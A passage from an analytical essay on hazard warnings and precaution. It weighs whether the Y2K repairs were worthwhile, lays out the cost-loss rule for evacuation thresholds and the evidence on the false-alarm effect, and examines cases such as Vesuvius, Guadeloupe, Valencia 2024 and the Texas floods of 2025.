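The Senate committee listed hundreds of failures around the world. An American military satellite intelligence system broke down shortly after midnight Greenwich time. A bank fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. The Navajo Nation police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and worked by hand until 19 January. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. Some repairs also caused problems. In one Florida county, 20,000 customers got their water bills a month late after a change intended to prevent Y2K errors.

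The committee could not verify every case, and some faults on its list may have had other causes. But it probably also missed many faults, because organisations had no reason to advertise their mistakes. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

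Even allowing for unreported cases, the damage was far smaller than some forecasters had expected. Computerworld reported one analyst's prediction of $1.1 trillion in damage worldwide, not counting lawsuits and insurance.

### The case that much of the work was unnecessary

Before 2000, the economist John Quiggin argued that most organisations should "fix on failure", or wait for something to break and then repair it. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points to Italy, where the official body for the problem first met in February 1999. Its head thought only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the New Year. Some Italian courts had computer failures, and one lost its 1999 data, but essential services kept running. Small firms that had done little also had few reported problems.

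Quiggin argues that people could have predicted in 1999 that critical systems would not fail in 2000. The Gartner Group had expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, the same ratio predicted no critical failures in 2000. But Brown and Campbell note that errors before the date tended to affect forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can often do without for a while. The lack of critical failures in 1999 was therefore weaker evidence about systems that would first process the year 00 at midnight.

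Anderson's evidence is stronger because he published it three weeks before 1 January 2000. In July 1998 he had told Cambridge University that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption. The university then checked systems across its departments and colleges, including hospital equipment, particle accelerators and ordinary offices. Staff could fix most of the faulty machines by resetting the date by hand. None of the machines they had to replace would have caused a catastrophe by failing in January. If an electronic door lock broke, for instance, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour. Anderson concluded that small businesses that had done nothing had probably acted rationally.

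Fears about embedded chips also proved greatly exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results indicated a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

Quiggin blames the overspending on incentives. Someone who argued against a repair would get little credit if nothing went wrong but could face blame or a lawsuit if something did, while a manager who checked too much was unlikely to be sued. The pressure that finally made managers act could therefore also make them do too much. One Cambridge department, for example, used the problem to ask for a new microwave oven. Quiggin thinks the fear of lawsuits helps explain why only English-speaking countries made a large effort. But lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because Sweden came top of the Cooperation Center's index of spending, and the Senate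 committee notes that some analysts believed Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States.

### The case that the repairs prevented serious harm

Organisations found many faults before 2000. Britain's defence ministry identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical. It reported that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work. The British tax authority spent £30 million on repairs and estimated that dealing with a failure of its main systems could have cost up to ten times as much. Both bodies had an interest in justifying their budgets, but others found faults too. In a comment on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, a reader who had worked on laboratory software describes finding errors that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients.

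Defenders say Italy was fortunate partly because it depended less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for a rich country, and adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. The Cooperation Center's figures also support this explanation less than the Center suggests. Its spending index ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria even after adjusting for the number of automated systems in each country, so something else must account for much of the gap.

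Falling prices are a better explanation. In 1996 a repair cost $1 to $2 per line of code on a large business computer. Automated tools later cut this to a few cents, so a country that started late could do the same work for much less. Late starters also knew which equipment others had found safe. Many of them turned their computers' clocks back, which was quick but temporary, and had staff ready to work by hand. The Senate committee thinks outsiders underestimated how much countries repaired in the last two months of 1999.

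Software companies also sent the same corrections to customers everywhere, including those who had never planned for the problem. Cambridge's largest machines, such as its scanners, needed such corrections, and the manufacturers supplied them in time. Anderson's finding that the university could have done nothing therefore depends on its suppliers having provided these corrections.

Quiggin replies that if other countries could benefit from American work, Australia should have waited and done the same. He may be right about Australia, but the United States could not have waited, because someone had to write the tools and find the faults first. The countries and firms that started early were mostly those for which waiting was riskiest.

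The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Quiggin accepts that repairs were necessary and successful in large organisations whose critical systems depended on correct dates, and Anderson still thought in December 1999 that a big bank might collapse. Defenders have much less evidence for the campaigns aimed at small businesses or for the checks on every fax machine. Repairing the large central systems was probably justified, while much of the remaining money went on things that people could have fixed after they broke. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the $100 billion went to each.

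### The prevention paradox

Successful prevention leaves no visible disaster, so the danger looks exaggerated afterwards. People often call this the prevention paradox, although epidemiologists first used the term for something else. Y2K is an extreme case because the repairs removed the hazard itself, and a repaired program just printed the right date. At Pinatubo, by contrast, the volcano still erupted after people had left, and anyone could see what would have happened to them. People in Taiwan could look at countries where COVID-19 had spread.

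In *An echo of Y2K*, Quiggin (2009) noted that climate change doubters had mostly gone along with the Y2K effort beforehand. Once the danger had passed quietly at New Year, they soon began to cite Y2K as an example of experts raising a false alarm.

The paradox also protects officials from criticism. If nothing goes wrong, they can say that their work prevented failures, whether or not it did. The British government said in its final report that "the hard work and money invested paid off". Australia's account of its A$12 billion national effort was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. The National Academies found surprisingly little research on the problem from after the deadline, and suggested that people saw no reason to study something they had dismissed as a non-event or a hoax.

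Comparing updated and outdated copies of the same program gives better evidence, because it shows directly what the repair prevented. Some shops had not installed a free update to their credit card software, and the old version charged their customers' cards more than once, which was a nuisance rather than a disaster. In France, more than 15% of small businesses reportedly had malfunctions. A survey of how long these lasted and what they cost would have tested Quiggin's advice on a large scale.

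Comparing similar organisations that had spent very different amounts would also have been useful. Anderson knew of one English water company spending about £30 million and another spending around 1% of that. If both supplied water normally in January, and the second had not caught up at the last minute, most of the first company's money was probably wasted.

Neither comparison would show what might have happened in a large bank or a tax office, because almost all of them made repairs. The best evidence for these organisations would be records of tests on unrepaired systems with their clocks set forward. The records would need to show how many systems stopped, how many produced wrong figures without anyone noticing, and how long staff took to fix them. Many organisations must have had such records, but few had reason to publish them.

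## The cost of acting and the price of false alarms

Many organisations that repaired their computers before 2000 never learned whether the money had been well spent. A government has the same problem when it evacuates a town and then no disaster follows. The less likely the harm is, the cheaper protective action has to be to be worth taking.

### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if the hazard arrives and nobody has acted, and p the probability that it arrives. Suppose that acting prevents the whole loss. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens, while someone who doesn't act loses pL on average. So acting is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or

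p > C/L

By this rule a very expensive evacuation can be cheap, and a small precaution can cost too much if the danger is remote enough.

Most actions prevent only part of the loss, because some people never hear the order, others stay, and nobody can move the houses. If acting prevents a fraction e of the loss, the rule becomes

p > C/(eL)

Evacuating a hypothetical river town would cost $2 million in transport, shelter and lost work. A flood that caught everyone at home would do $100 million of harm, including deaths at the value the government puts on saving a life. If evacuation prevented all of this harm, residents should leave whenever the chance of a flood was above 2%. If it prevented 40% of the harm, the threshold would be 5%.

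A town that always evacuated at a 5% chance of flooding would evacuate 20 times, on average, for each flood. The 20 evacuations would cost $40 million, which is what the one useful evacuation would save. The town can therefore tolerate up to 19 false alarms for each true one, or eL/C − 1 in general.

| Share of the loss prevented | Break-even probability | False alarms per true alarm at break-even |
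|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 49 |
| 40% | 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 10% | 9 |
| 4% | 50% | 1 |

At break-even the town gains nothing by evacuating. If evacuating prevented 40% of the loss and the town left only when the chance of a flood was 10%, it would have nine false alarms for each correct one, and those ten evacuations would cost $20 million and save $40 million. But the town would also stay home for some floods that had looked less likely.

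### A threshold for Vesuvius

Volcanoes are a hard case for the rule because an evacuation can last for months. Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, observe that a few people usually make the decision subjectively, with little numerical help. Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, showed that the threshold can be expressed through the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the order. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, write it as

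C/L = (R/V)/E

where R is the economic loss per evacuee, V is what the authorities will pay to save a life, L is the value of the lives the evacuation would save, and E is the share of evacuees who would otherwise die. The number of evacuees cancels out, so a large city has the same threshold as a village if the other figures are the same.

The calculation for Vesuvius based V, the value of a life saved, on a scheme that offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 a person, to move out of the most dangerous zone. It put a long-term resident's chance of dying in an eruption at about 1%, so the offer implies roughly €860,000 for each life saved, which was rounded down to €800,000. Three months away from home would cost about €8,000 a person, or 1% of V. E, the share of evacuees whose lives would be saved, was set at 10%, because simulations suggested that hot flows of ash and gas would cover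 10% to 20% of the surrounding area and some residents would fail to get out in time. Evacuation is therefore worth its cost when the probability of an eruption exceeds 0.01/0.10, or 10%.

The value of a life is the least reliable number, since the officials who set the €30,000 probably did not base it on the risk of dying. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) cites official values of $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. If we put these into the Vesuvius formula and treat a dollar as a euro, the threshold falls to about 3% and 0.6%. Officials who agree about the danger from the volcano could therefore still disagree about whether to evacuate if they value a life differently.

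The threshold also depends on how narrowly the authorities can draw the danger zone. At Campi Flegrei, a wide volcanic depression near Naples, a vent could open in many places. Marzocchi and Woo divide the area into small cells and assume that a flow would kill everyone in any cell it reached, which makes E equal to 1 and lowers the threshold to 1%. By that standard, a rough estimate of a 3% chance that flows would reach Clark Air Base already justified evacuating it in May 1991. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) develops a similar method for places where the next vent could open almost anywhere, and expresses the result as a break-even probability of death.

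Governments can justify smaller precautions at a lower probability of disaster. While an eruption is still unlikely, for example, they can put emergency services on alert or reserve buses. Taiwan took a similar precaution when it sent inspectors onto flights from Wuhan.

### Why officials don't follow the rule

The rule is based on everyone's combined costs and benefits, but people decide according to their own. Some Nigerian workers went out in dangerous heat because nobody else would cover their lost pay, even though a day's pay is small compared with a life. Marzocchi and Woo suggest that giving evacuees food or a living allowance lowers the cost of evacuation and therefore the threshold. Strictly, an allowance only moves the cost from evacuees to taxpayers, but it is still useful because more people will leave if they can afford to.

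Blame also distorts the decision. Suppose an official expects blame c for a false alarm and blame m for failing to act before a disaster. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected blame is (1 − p)c for acting and pm for waiting, so the official will act only when p is greater than c/(c + m). If the two kinds of blame are equal, the official will wait until the disaster is more likely than not. The official in the river town would order an evacuation at 5% only if the blame for a missed flood were more than 19 times the blame for a false alarm.

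Marzocchi and Woo found that, in exercises near Naples and Auckland, some volcanologists waited for a fairly high probability of an eruption before raising the alarm. Waiting protects the scientist, who avoids a false alarm and can plead a lack of evidence if the volcano erupts. But someone living on the slopes might find even a 5% chance of a deadly flow intolerable. Managers facing the year 2000 problem had the opposite incentive, to act rather than wait, because they feared lawsuits.

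Marzocchi and Woo want governments to agree on evacuation thresholds before a crisis, so that an official can later show why an evacuation was reasonable. This would help protect officials from blame, but someone still has to estimate the probability. If experts' estimates for the river town run from 10% to 30%, their disagreement doesn't matter because every estimate is above the threshold, but if they run from 1% to 20%, some fall below it and experts can still disagree about whether to evacuate.

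Officials can also wait for more information, while the simple rule compares acting now with never acting. Marzocchi and Woo consider a government that has reached its threshold but could wait for the next scientific bulletin. They advise it to evacuate at once if

U(later) − U(now) > O × C/L

U is the share of people still in danger when the volcano erupts, depending on whether the order comes now or after the next bulletin, and O is the odds that the threat will fall rather than rise before that bulletin. With even odds and C/L at 10%, the government should order the evacuation now if waiting would leave more than another 10% of the people in danger. Around Naples, where traffic could block the roads, a delay of a day or two might leave that many behind. The formula is biased towards leaving early because it counts the full loss whenever the threat rises, even though the threat can rise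 without an eruption following.

*Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* points out that where people can get out within hours, officials can wait until volcanologists are quite sure. Officials at Haicheng could wait for the foreshocks for the same reason, though false alarms had already occurred there.

### Do people stop responding?

Ardid and colleagues tested how many false alarms might be tolerable by running a forecasting program on past earthquake records from five volcanoes. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they calculate that acting on the forecasts could have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms. Each alarm would only have closed some trails and the summit. But the test covered one eruption over at most two years, so the trails would have closed at least once every 18 days on average. The calculation assumes that people would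 still have obeyed the alert before the real eruption, and Ardid and colleagues support more cautious thresholds only if the public's trust can be kept.

People may ignore a warning after too many false ones, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Most of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, holding other factors constant. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher when the false-alarm rate was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate typically varies between areas.

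Simmons and Sutter found a large effect, but they counted casualties and did not observe what people did. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a warning. When a county's false-alarm share was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet nearly 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and the actual and perceived shares did not predict each other. It is hard to see how false alarms could deter people who did not notice them, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about the finding.

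A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to five years of county records. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm. Some of those counties may have had only a few warnings, which would make the measure noisy and a real effect harder to detect.

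Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted freeze cost $5,000, so they should have salted whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. A computer advised some of them to salt at a 10% chance and others at 20%, 30% or 40%. At the 10% setting, 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, and participants trusted it less and made worse decisions. Raising the setting from 20% to 30% made no significant difference. At 40%, people followed the advice less, perhaps because it missed too many frosts. Telling people the probability of frost helped more than reducing false alarms.

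Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, randomly assigned people in Britain to receive forecasts of differing accuracy over nine imaginary seasons. One group had a 47% chance of a false alarm each season, compared with 14% for those with accurate forecasts. People who had experienced more false alarms were willing to pay less for protection when a warning came, but this effect was small compared with the effect of the probability given in the forecast. People who had experienced missed alarms were willing to pay more, even when they received a warning.

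The cry-wolf effect is probably real but too small to justify withholding a warning about a serious danger. Suppose distrust cut the share of the loss prevented in the river town from 40% to 30%, while the cost of evacuating stayed the same. The threshold would rise from 5% to 6.7%, and the town could tolerate 14 false alarms per flood instead of 19. Each flood would also do $10 million more harm, so the authorities would have good reason to protect their credibility.

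Forecasters can't save lives simply by issuing fewer warnings. Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that false alarms and lead time had about equal effects on casualties, and concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing warnings anyway. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but the 2009 results suggest that the change would have made little difference to the number of deaths.

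Explaining a false alarm afterwards may help more. Many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed distinguished a reasonable warning that didn't come true from an unjustified one, and UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about what happened. But all this evidence comes from small decisions, such as sheltering from a tornado, which usually takes less than an hour. A family that has lost months of income to an unnecessary evacuation may be much harder to persuade to act on the next warning.

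### Guadeloupe, 1976

In the summer of 1976 La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began throwing out steam and ash after months of earthquakes. In August the authorities evacuated roughly 70,000 people and kept them away for months. The steam explosions continued, but no magma reached the surface and the feared eruption never came.

In Guadeloupe, two prominent scientists disagreed in public about the volcano. Haroun Tazieff argued that it was only releasing steam and did not threaten the towns, while Claude Allègre thought magma might be rising and supported the evacuation. Neither side had a measurement that the other would accept. Scientists at Pinatubo faced the same question in 1991 and largely answered it by measuring gas.

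In 1902 Mount Pelée, on the nearby French island of Martinique, had killed about 28,000 people in and around a town that officials had not evacuated. With that precedent, the authorities might have thought a 10% chance of a similar eruption more than enough to justify an evacuation. Tazieff turned out to be right about the danger, but that doesn't make the order to leave a mistake. By the Vesuvius figures, evacuating at those odds would be worth the cost even if nine out of ten such evacuations proved unnecessary.

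The length of the evacuation is harder to defend. Six months away would cost each person about twice as much as three, which would raise the Vesuvius threshold from 10% to 20%. But once people have left, the money already spent no longer matters, and officials have to decide each day whether to keep them away for another. At €8,000 for three months, a day costs about €90 a person. If a tenth of the evacuees would die in an eruption, another day away is worthwhile if the chance of an eruption that day is above about 1 in 900. These are Italian costs from 30 years later, so they only illustrate the method. But a daily test would have required the authorities to keep reassessing whether the danger was high enough to justify the evacuation.

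### Santorini and the Pacific, 2025

Early in 2025, thousands of earthquakes shook the sea floor near Santorini, a Greek island that is part of a volcano. The authorities closed schools and told people to avoid large indoor gatherings and some harbours. More than 10,000 people left by ferry and plane, most of them by choice. The strongest earthquake was slightly above magnitude 5, no eruption followed, and life returned to normal over the following weeks.

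Santorini avoided some of Guadeloupe's difficulties. Closing schools cost far less than evacuating the island, and households could weigh the risk for themselves, although those without savings or relatives elsewhere had less choice. There were also few tourists because it was winter. The same precautions in August would have cost much more, and officials might have faced pressure to demand stronger evidence.

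A tsunami evacuation is usually far cheaper because it lasts only hours. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula on 29 July 2025, authorities around the Pacific told millions of people to leave the shore. The tsunami flooded parts of the Russian coast near the earthquake but did little damage in most of the places that evacuated. By the Vesuvius figures, if a tsunami would drown a tenth of the evacuees had they stayed, leaving for half a day would be worthwhile when the chance of that tsunami was about 1 in 1,800. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, a chance of 1 in 180 would be enough. Evacuating also carries physical risks, and in Japan a woman died when her car went off a cliff as she was evacuating.

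A tsunami did cross the ocean in July, so the alerts were near misses rather than false alarms. Forecasters often predict a hazard correctly without knowing how much harm it will do in a particular place. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres, and explains that the damage on shore also depended on the tide and the shape of the coast. A near miss can also serve as a rehearsal. Island Security Policy Institute's *World Tsunami Awareness Day* (2026) uses the July warning in Hawaii to teach islanders about alert levels and evacuation zones.

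### Alarms sent by mistake

Tsunami sirens sounded by mistake along the coast of Washington state on 29 November 2026. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake had struck off Alaska's Aleutian Islands, and the National Weather Service had issued a tsunami warning for that area only. According to OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026), state staff saw the warning and set off the sirens before they fully understood it. In the town of Ilwaco, residents reported gridlock and minor collisions as people drove toward high ground.

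The staff had time to check the message. A state study of a much larger earthquake off Alaska found that several places on Washington's coast would have more than three hours before the first wave. Reading the message would have taken a few minutes and prevented the evacuation. The agency admitted the mistake by the next day and promised a review, but a member of Ilwaco's council feared that people had lost faith in the system.

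Israel's first public earthquake alert, in October 2024, was a false alarm. The system misidentified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*).

Repeated false alarms may do more damage than a single one. In Carnation, another town in Washington state, dam sirens have gone off by mistake many times. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, even though she knew this was probably the wrong decision.

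## Do the four conditions explain success?

The Pinatubo evacuation and the year 2000 repairs are well known because they turned out well, which makes them poor evidence about causes. Someone foresaw the danger in all six successes, but geologists also foresaw it at Nevado del Ruiz, where the warning failed. A shared feature can help explain success only if it is more common among successes than among failures. If three-quarters of successful warnings and three-quarters of failed ones had a precedent, knowing about the precedent would not help predict whether the next warning would succeed.

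A condition may be necessary for timely action, sufficient for it, or merely helpful. A single success without the condition shows that it is not necessary, and a single failure with it shows that it is not sufficient. A helpful condition makes timely action more likely, but no single case can show whether it does. That would take a large sample of warnings, chosen without regard to their outcomes, and nobody has assembled one for major disasters. The World Risk Poll comes closest, but it covers households rather than governments.

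### The six successes

| Case | Escalating signals | Precedent | Clear ownership | Cheap action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinatubo, 1991 | Present: magma rose, then explosions grew | Absent: 500 years since the last eruption | Partial: one man set the alert level, many officials ordered evacuations | Partial: needed trucks and camps |
| Haicheng, 1975 | Present: foreshocks | Partial: earthquakes in other provinces | Partial: depended on the local official | Present: people walked outdoors |
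| Simeulue, 2004 | Absent: one earthquake, then the wave | Present: the 1907 tsunami | Absent: each family decided | Present: a run uphill |
| Bangladesh and Odisha | Present: forecasters tracked storms for days | Present: earlier cyclones | Present: standing orders and trained staff | Partial: cheap only near a shelter |
| Taiwan, 2020 | Partial: reports from Wuhan, no local cases | Present: SARS | Present: a command centre | Present: the first steps used existing staff |
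| Year 2000 problem | Partial: a few early failures | Absent | Present: each owner, under pressure from regulators | Partial: worthwhile mainly for large systems |

These ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could rate several of them one step higher or lower. But Pinatubo clearly had no precedent and Simeulue had no escalation, so neither condition is necessary for success. Ownership isn't necessary either, at least where people can save themselves without anyone's permission.

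Low-burden action is the only condition that is never absent. This is not very surprising, because people seldom take precautions that seem more burdensome than the losses they could prevent.

Where a condition was missing, something else often served the same purpose. At Pinatubo, where people had no memory of an eruption, Maurice Krafft's film showed them one. Engineers preparing computers for the year 2000 could set a clock forward and watch a program fail. These substitutes make the four conditions more believable as an account of how people come to act, but also harder to disprove, because anyone can find a substitute after the event.

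### Cyclone Nargis, 2008

Cyclone Nargis came ashore in the Irrawaddy delta of Myanmar on 2 May 2008 and drove a storm surge 40 kilometres inland. The official toll was 84,537 dead and 53,836 missing. Critics allege that officials stopped counting to limit the political damage.

Forecasters had followed the storm since late April. They first expected it to strike Bangladesh or southeastern India, and on 29 April it weakened. It then turned east and strengthened rapidly on 1 May. Indian forecasters reportedly warned Myanmar 48 hours before the storm arrived. Tun Lwin, who headed Myanmar's weather department and was well known from television, also warned of the storm. Most officials and residents of the delta took little notice, and few people left.

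The military government had the authority to organise an evacuation, but it would have had trouble finding anywhere to send people because the delta is low and flat and had hardly any cyclone shelters. The government also had no useful precedent. Myanmar's deadliest cyclone of the twentieth century, in 1968, killed more than 1,000 people, far fewer than Nargis, and a 2006 storm slightly stronger than Nargis had done much less harm.

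Official studies after the disaster mainly covered the damage and future warnings. In June 2008, ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, surveyed the disaster area with the government and the UN to measure the impact and the need for aid. WMO, the UN's weather agency, recommended developing early warning systems for cyclones and storm surges.

The death toll from Nargis fits the four-condition explanation well, because precedent and easy protective action were absent and the other two conditions were weak. It fits other explanations equally well, including poverty and an indifferent government. The 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh killed about as many people, even though residents remembered an earlier disaster and there were thousands of volunteers. Neither coast had enough strong buildings, which may explain more of the two death tolls than anything about the warnings.

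### Valencia, 2024

Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest level, for the interior of Valencia province at 7.36 a.m. on 29 October 2024. The regional government sent an alert to mobile phones at 8.11 p.m., more than twelve and a half hours later.

By then many towns were under water. Floodwater had entered the town of Chiva at 11.30 a.m., and at 12.20 p.m. the emergency services alerted the local authorities along the Poyo, a ravine that runs through the suburbs south of the city of Valencia. At 1 p.m. Carlos Mazón, the regional president, said the storm would ease by 6 p.m. The Poyo burst its banks in Torrent at about 6.30 p.m., and 62 people died downstream in Paiporta. The floods killed at least 242 people in Spain, 234 of them in Valencia province.

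Most of the victims died in places where no rain had fallen, so they could not have judged the danger by looking at the sky. Many were in underground garages. The phone alert advised people to stay indoors, which was good advice on an upper floor but could be fatal in a basement.

The regional government was responsible for the phone alert, and a judge has been investigating who within it failed to act. El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026) reports the judge's view that Salomé Pradas, the regional interior minister, and Emilio Argüeso, a senior emergency official, could have prevented deaths in La Torre, an outlying district of the city, by carrying out their duties. Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes* (2026) reports that the judge called the deaths clear evidence of negligence and ordered further evidence.

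Mazón, who announced his resignation in November 2025, has tried to clear himself. The judge answered that his argument incriminates Pradas (Diari La Veu, *La jutgessa sosté que la "tesi exculpatòria" de Mazón inculpa Pradas*, 2026). By late October 2026 he was taking part in the case as a kind of "potential" suspect with special legal status (Marco, *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*, 2026). These are an investigating judge's conclusions, not verdicts, but they show how a government can have a clear legal duty to warn while its members disagree about whose job it is.

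The signals escalated all day, and a phone alert costs almost nothing to send. Valencia also had precedents, though the region had used them badly. After a flood in 1957 killed at least 81 people, the government dug a new channel that carries the river Turia around the city. In 2024 the channel protected the centre but not the growing towns to the south. The authorities had built very little of a €200 million scheme proposed for those towns in 2008. Floods in 2019 led the region to create an emergency unit, which Mazón's government closed as a "superfluous expense".

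Other institutions acted on the same forecasts. The University of Valencia, which had set up an emergency committee years earlier, suspended classes the day before and closed entirely at noon. The provincial council sent its staff home by 2 p.m. Their decisions were easier because they had authority over their own staff and students and would have faced little criticism if the rain had stopped. No one seems to have checked whether the people they sent home were safer there, and some must have lived in the towns that flooded. Still, the storm, the region's history and the official forecasts were the same for the institutions that responded early and those that did not, and the early ones had a simple decision that was clearly theirs to make.

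### Central Texas, 2025

The US National Weather Service issued a flood watch for Kerr County, in the hills of central Texas, at 1.18 p.m. on 3 July 2025. At 1.14 a.m. on 4 July it sent a flash flood warning to mobile phones in part of the county, including the village of Hunt. The Guadalupe River reached flood stage there at about 3 a.m. and peaked at 37.5 feet (11.4 metres) at 5.10 a.m. The floods killed at least 135 people across the region, 117 of them in Kerr County.

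The notice at Hunt was long for a flash flood. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) gives a lead time of 106 minutes there, against a target of 65. Kerrville, the larger town 9.5 miles downstream, had only 26 minutes, because the first phone alert to cover it came at 5.34 a.m. Two hours earlier, forecasters had predicted moderate flooding there, but in a type of message that the weather service doesn't send to phones.

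The branch where the flood began had no river gauges upstream of Hunt, so the forecasters tried to get reports from people there. They started phoning county officials at about 3.38 a.m. They reached the sheriff's office at 4.32 and the county's emergency coordinator at 6.19.

Under Texas law, only local officials can order an evacuation. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) describes a county plan that rated flash floods "highly likely" and made the sheriff and Kerrville's police chief responsible for evacuation. The plan also listed who would stand in for absent officials. A flash flood warning was supposed to trigger "High Readiness", which could include evacuating low ground. On the night of the flood, the county judge, the elected head of the county, was away. The emergency coordinator was ill and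 asleep, and nobody was covering for him. State officials had held planning calls before the storm, but local officials did not have to join them.

Camp Mystic, a summer camp for girls near Hunt, lost 25 campers, two counsellors and its co-director, Dick Eastland. State rules required an evacuation plan for every occupied building, but the camp's written plan told campers to stay in their cabins and wait for instructions. The committees concluded that everyone could have walked the very short distance to higher ground at any time between the 1.14 warning and about 3 a.m. Eastland began the evacuation shortly after 3, taking girls from the nearest cabins by car to a recreation hall, and did not use the loudspeaker system. By the third trip the water was too deep for the remaining girls to walk out. At least 39 other adults were in that part of the camp, and none had a role in an evacuation.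 Some teenage counsellors led their campers out without waiting for help.

The county and the camp had both flooded many times before. In 1932 the river reached 36.6 feet at Hunt, less than a foot below the 2025 peak, and washed away at least three of the camp's cabins. The flood came at lunchtime, and the director sent the girls up a hill behind the dining hall. In 1987, when flooding was less severe at the camp, staff moved two cabins of girls to the recreation hall. The 2025 response began in much the same way, and the girls in the hall survived by climbing to a balcony inches above the water. Families on Simeulue retold the lesson of the 1907 tsunami for 97 years. Any evacuation plan the camp had based on its own floods was unwritten, and only Eastland would have known it.

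False alarms are an unlikely explanation, at least for the camp. The committees found only two flash flood warnings covering it in the summer months between October 2007 and July 2025.

Texas legislators say they have passed laws to correct all the deficiencies except counsellors' inability to contact the camp's owners during the flood (Nogueras Ramos, 2026, *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report*). New laws may help, but the old rules already required what the camp lacked, and the camp had passed state inspections. State policy was to send an inspector trained in food safety.

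### Comparing successes with failures

All four conditions nominally held in Texas. The warnings escalated, the river had flooded badly before, the county plan named the people in charge, and safety was a short walk away. Even together, then, the four conditions are not enough to ensure timely protective action.

The four conditions do little to separate the successes from the failures on a rough score that counts each condition as 1 when present, ½ when partial and 0 when absent. The six successes average 2.7 out of 4, and the three failures average 2.8. Among the failures, Texas scores 4, Valencia scores 3.5 if its precedent counts as partial, and Nargis scores 1, with half a point each for signals and ownership.

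A fair test has to rate ownership of the response on facts that someone could have checked beforehand, such as whether a deputy was on duty and whether the staff had practised. One could instead change the ratings for Valencia and Texas to absent because the people responsible didn't act. That would lower the failures' average to 2.2, and the conditions would seem to explain success again, but the ratings would then depend on the outcome they are supposed to explain.

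Nine hand-picked cases cannot support a statistical conclusion in either direction. All three failures killed enough people to attract wide attention, and all three involved water and wind. Smaller failures, and successes that nobody noticed, are missing.

### The ozone layer

The protection of the ozone layer is a useful extra case because the hazard was new, global and man-made. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up to a free oxygen atom and is ready to destroy more ozone:

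Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Because the chlorine survives, a small amount of CFCs can destroy a great deal of ozone, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer.

The signals did not escalate steadily. In American scientific reviews, the estimate of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, so the danger seemed to be shrinking. Then in May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, an "ozone hole" that no model had predicted.

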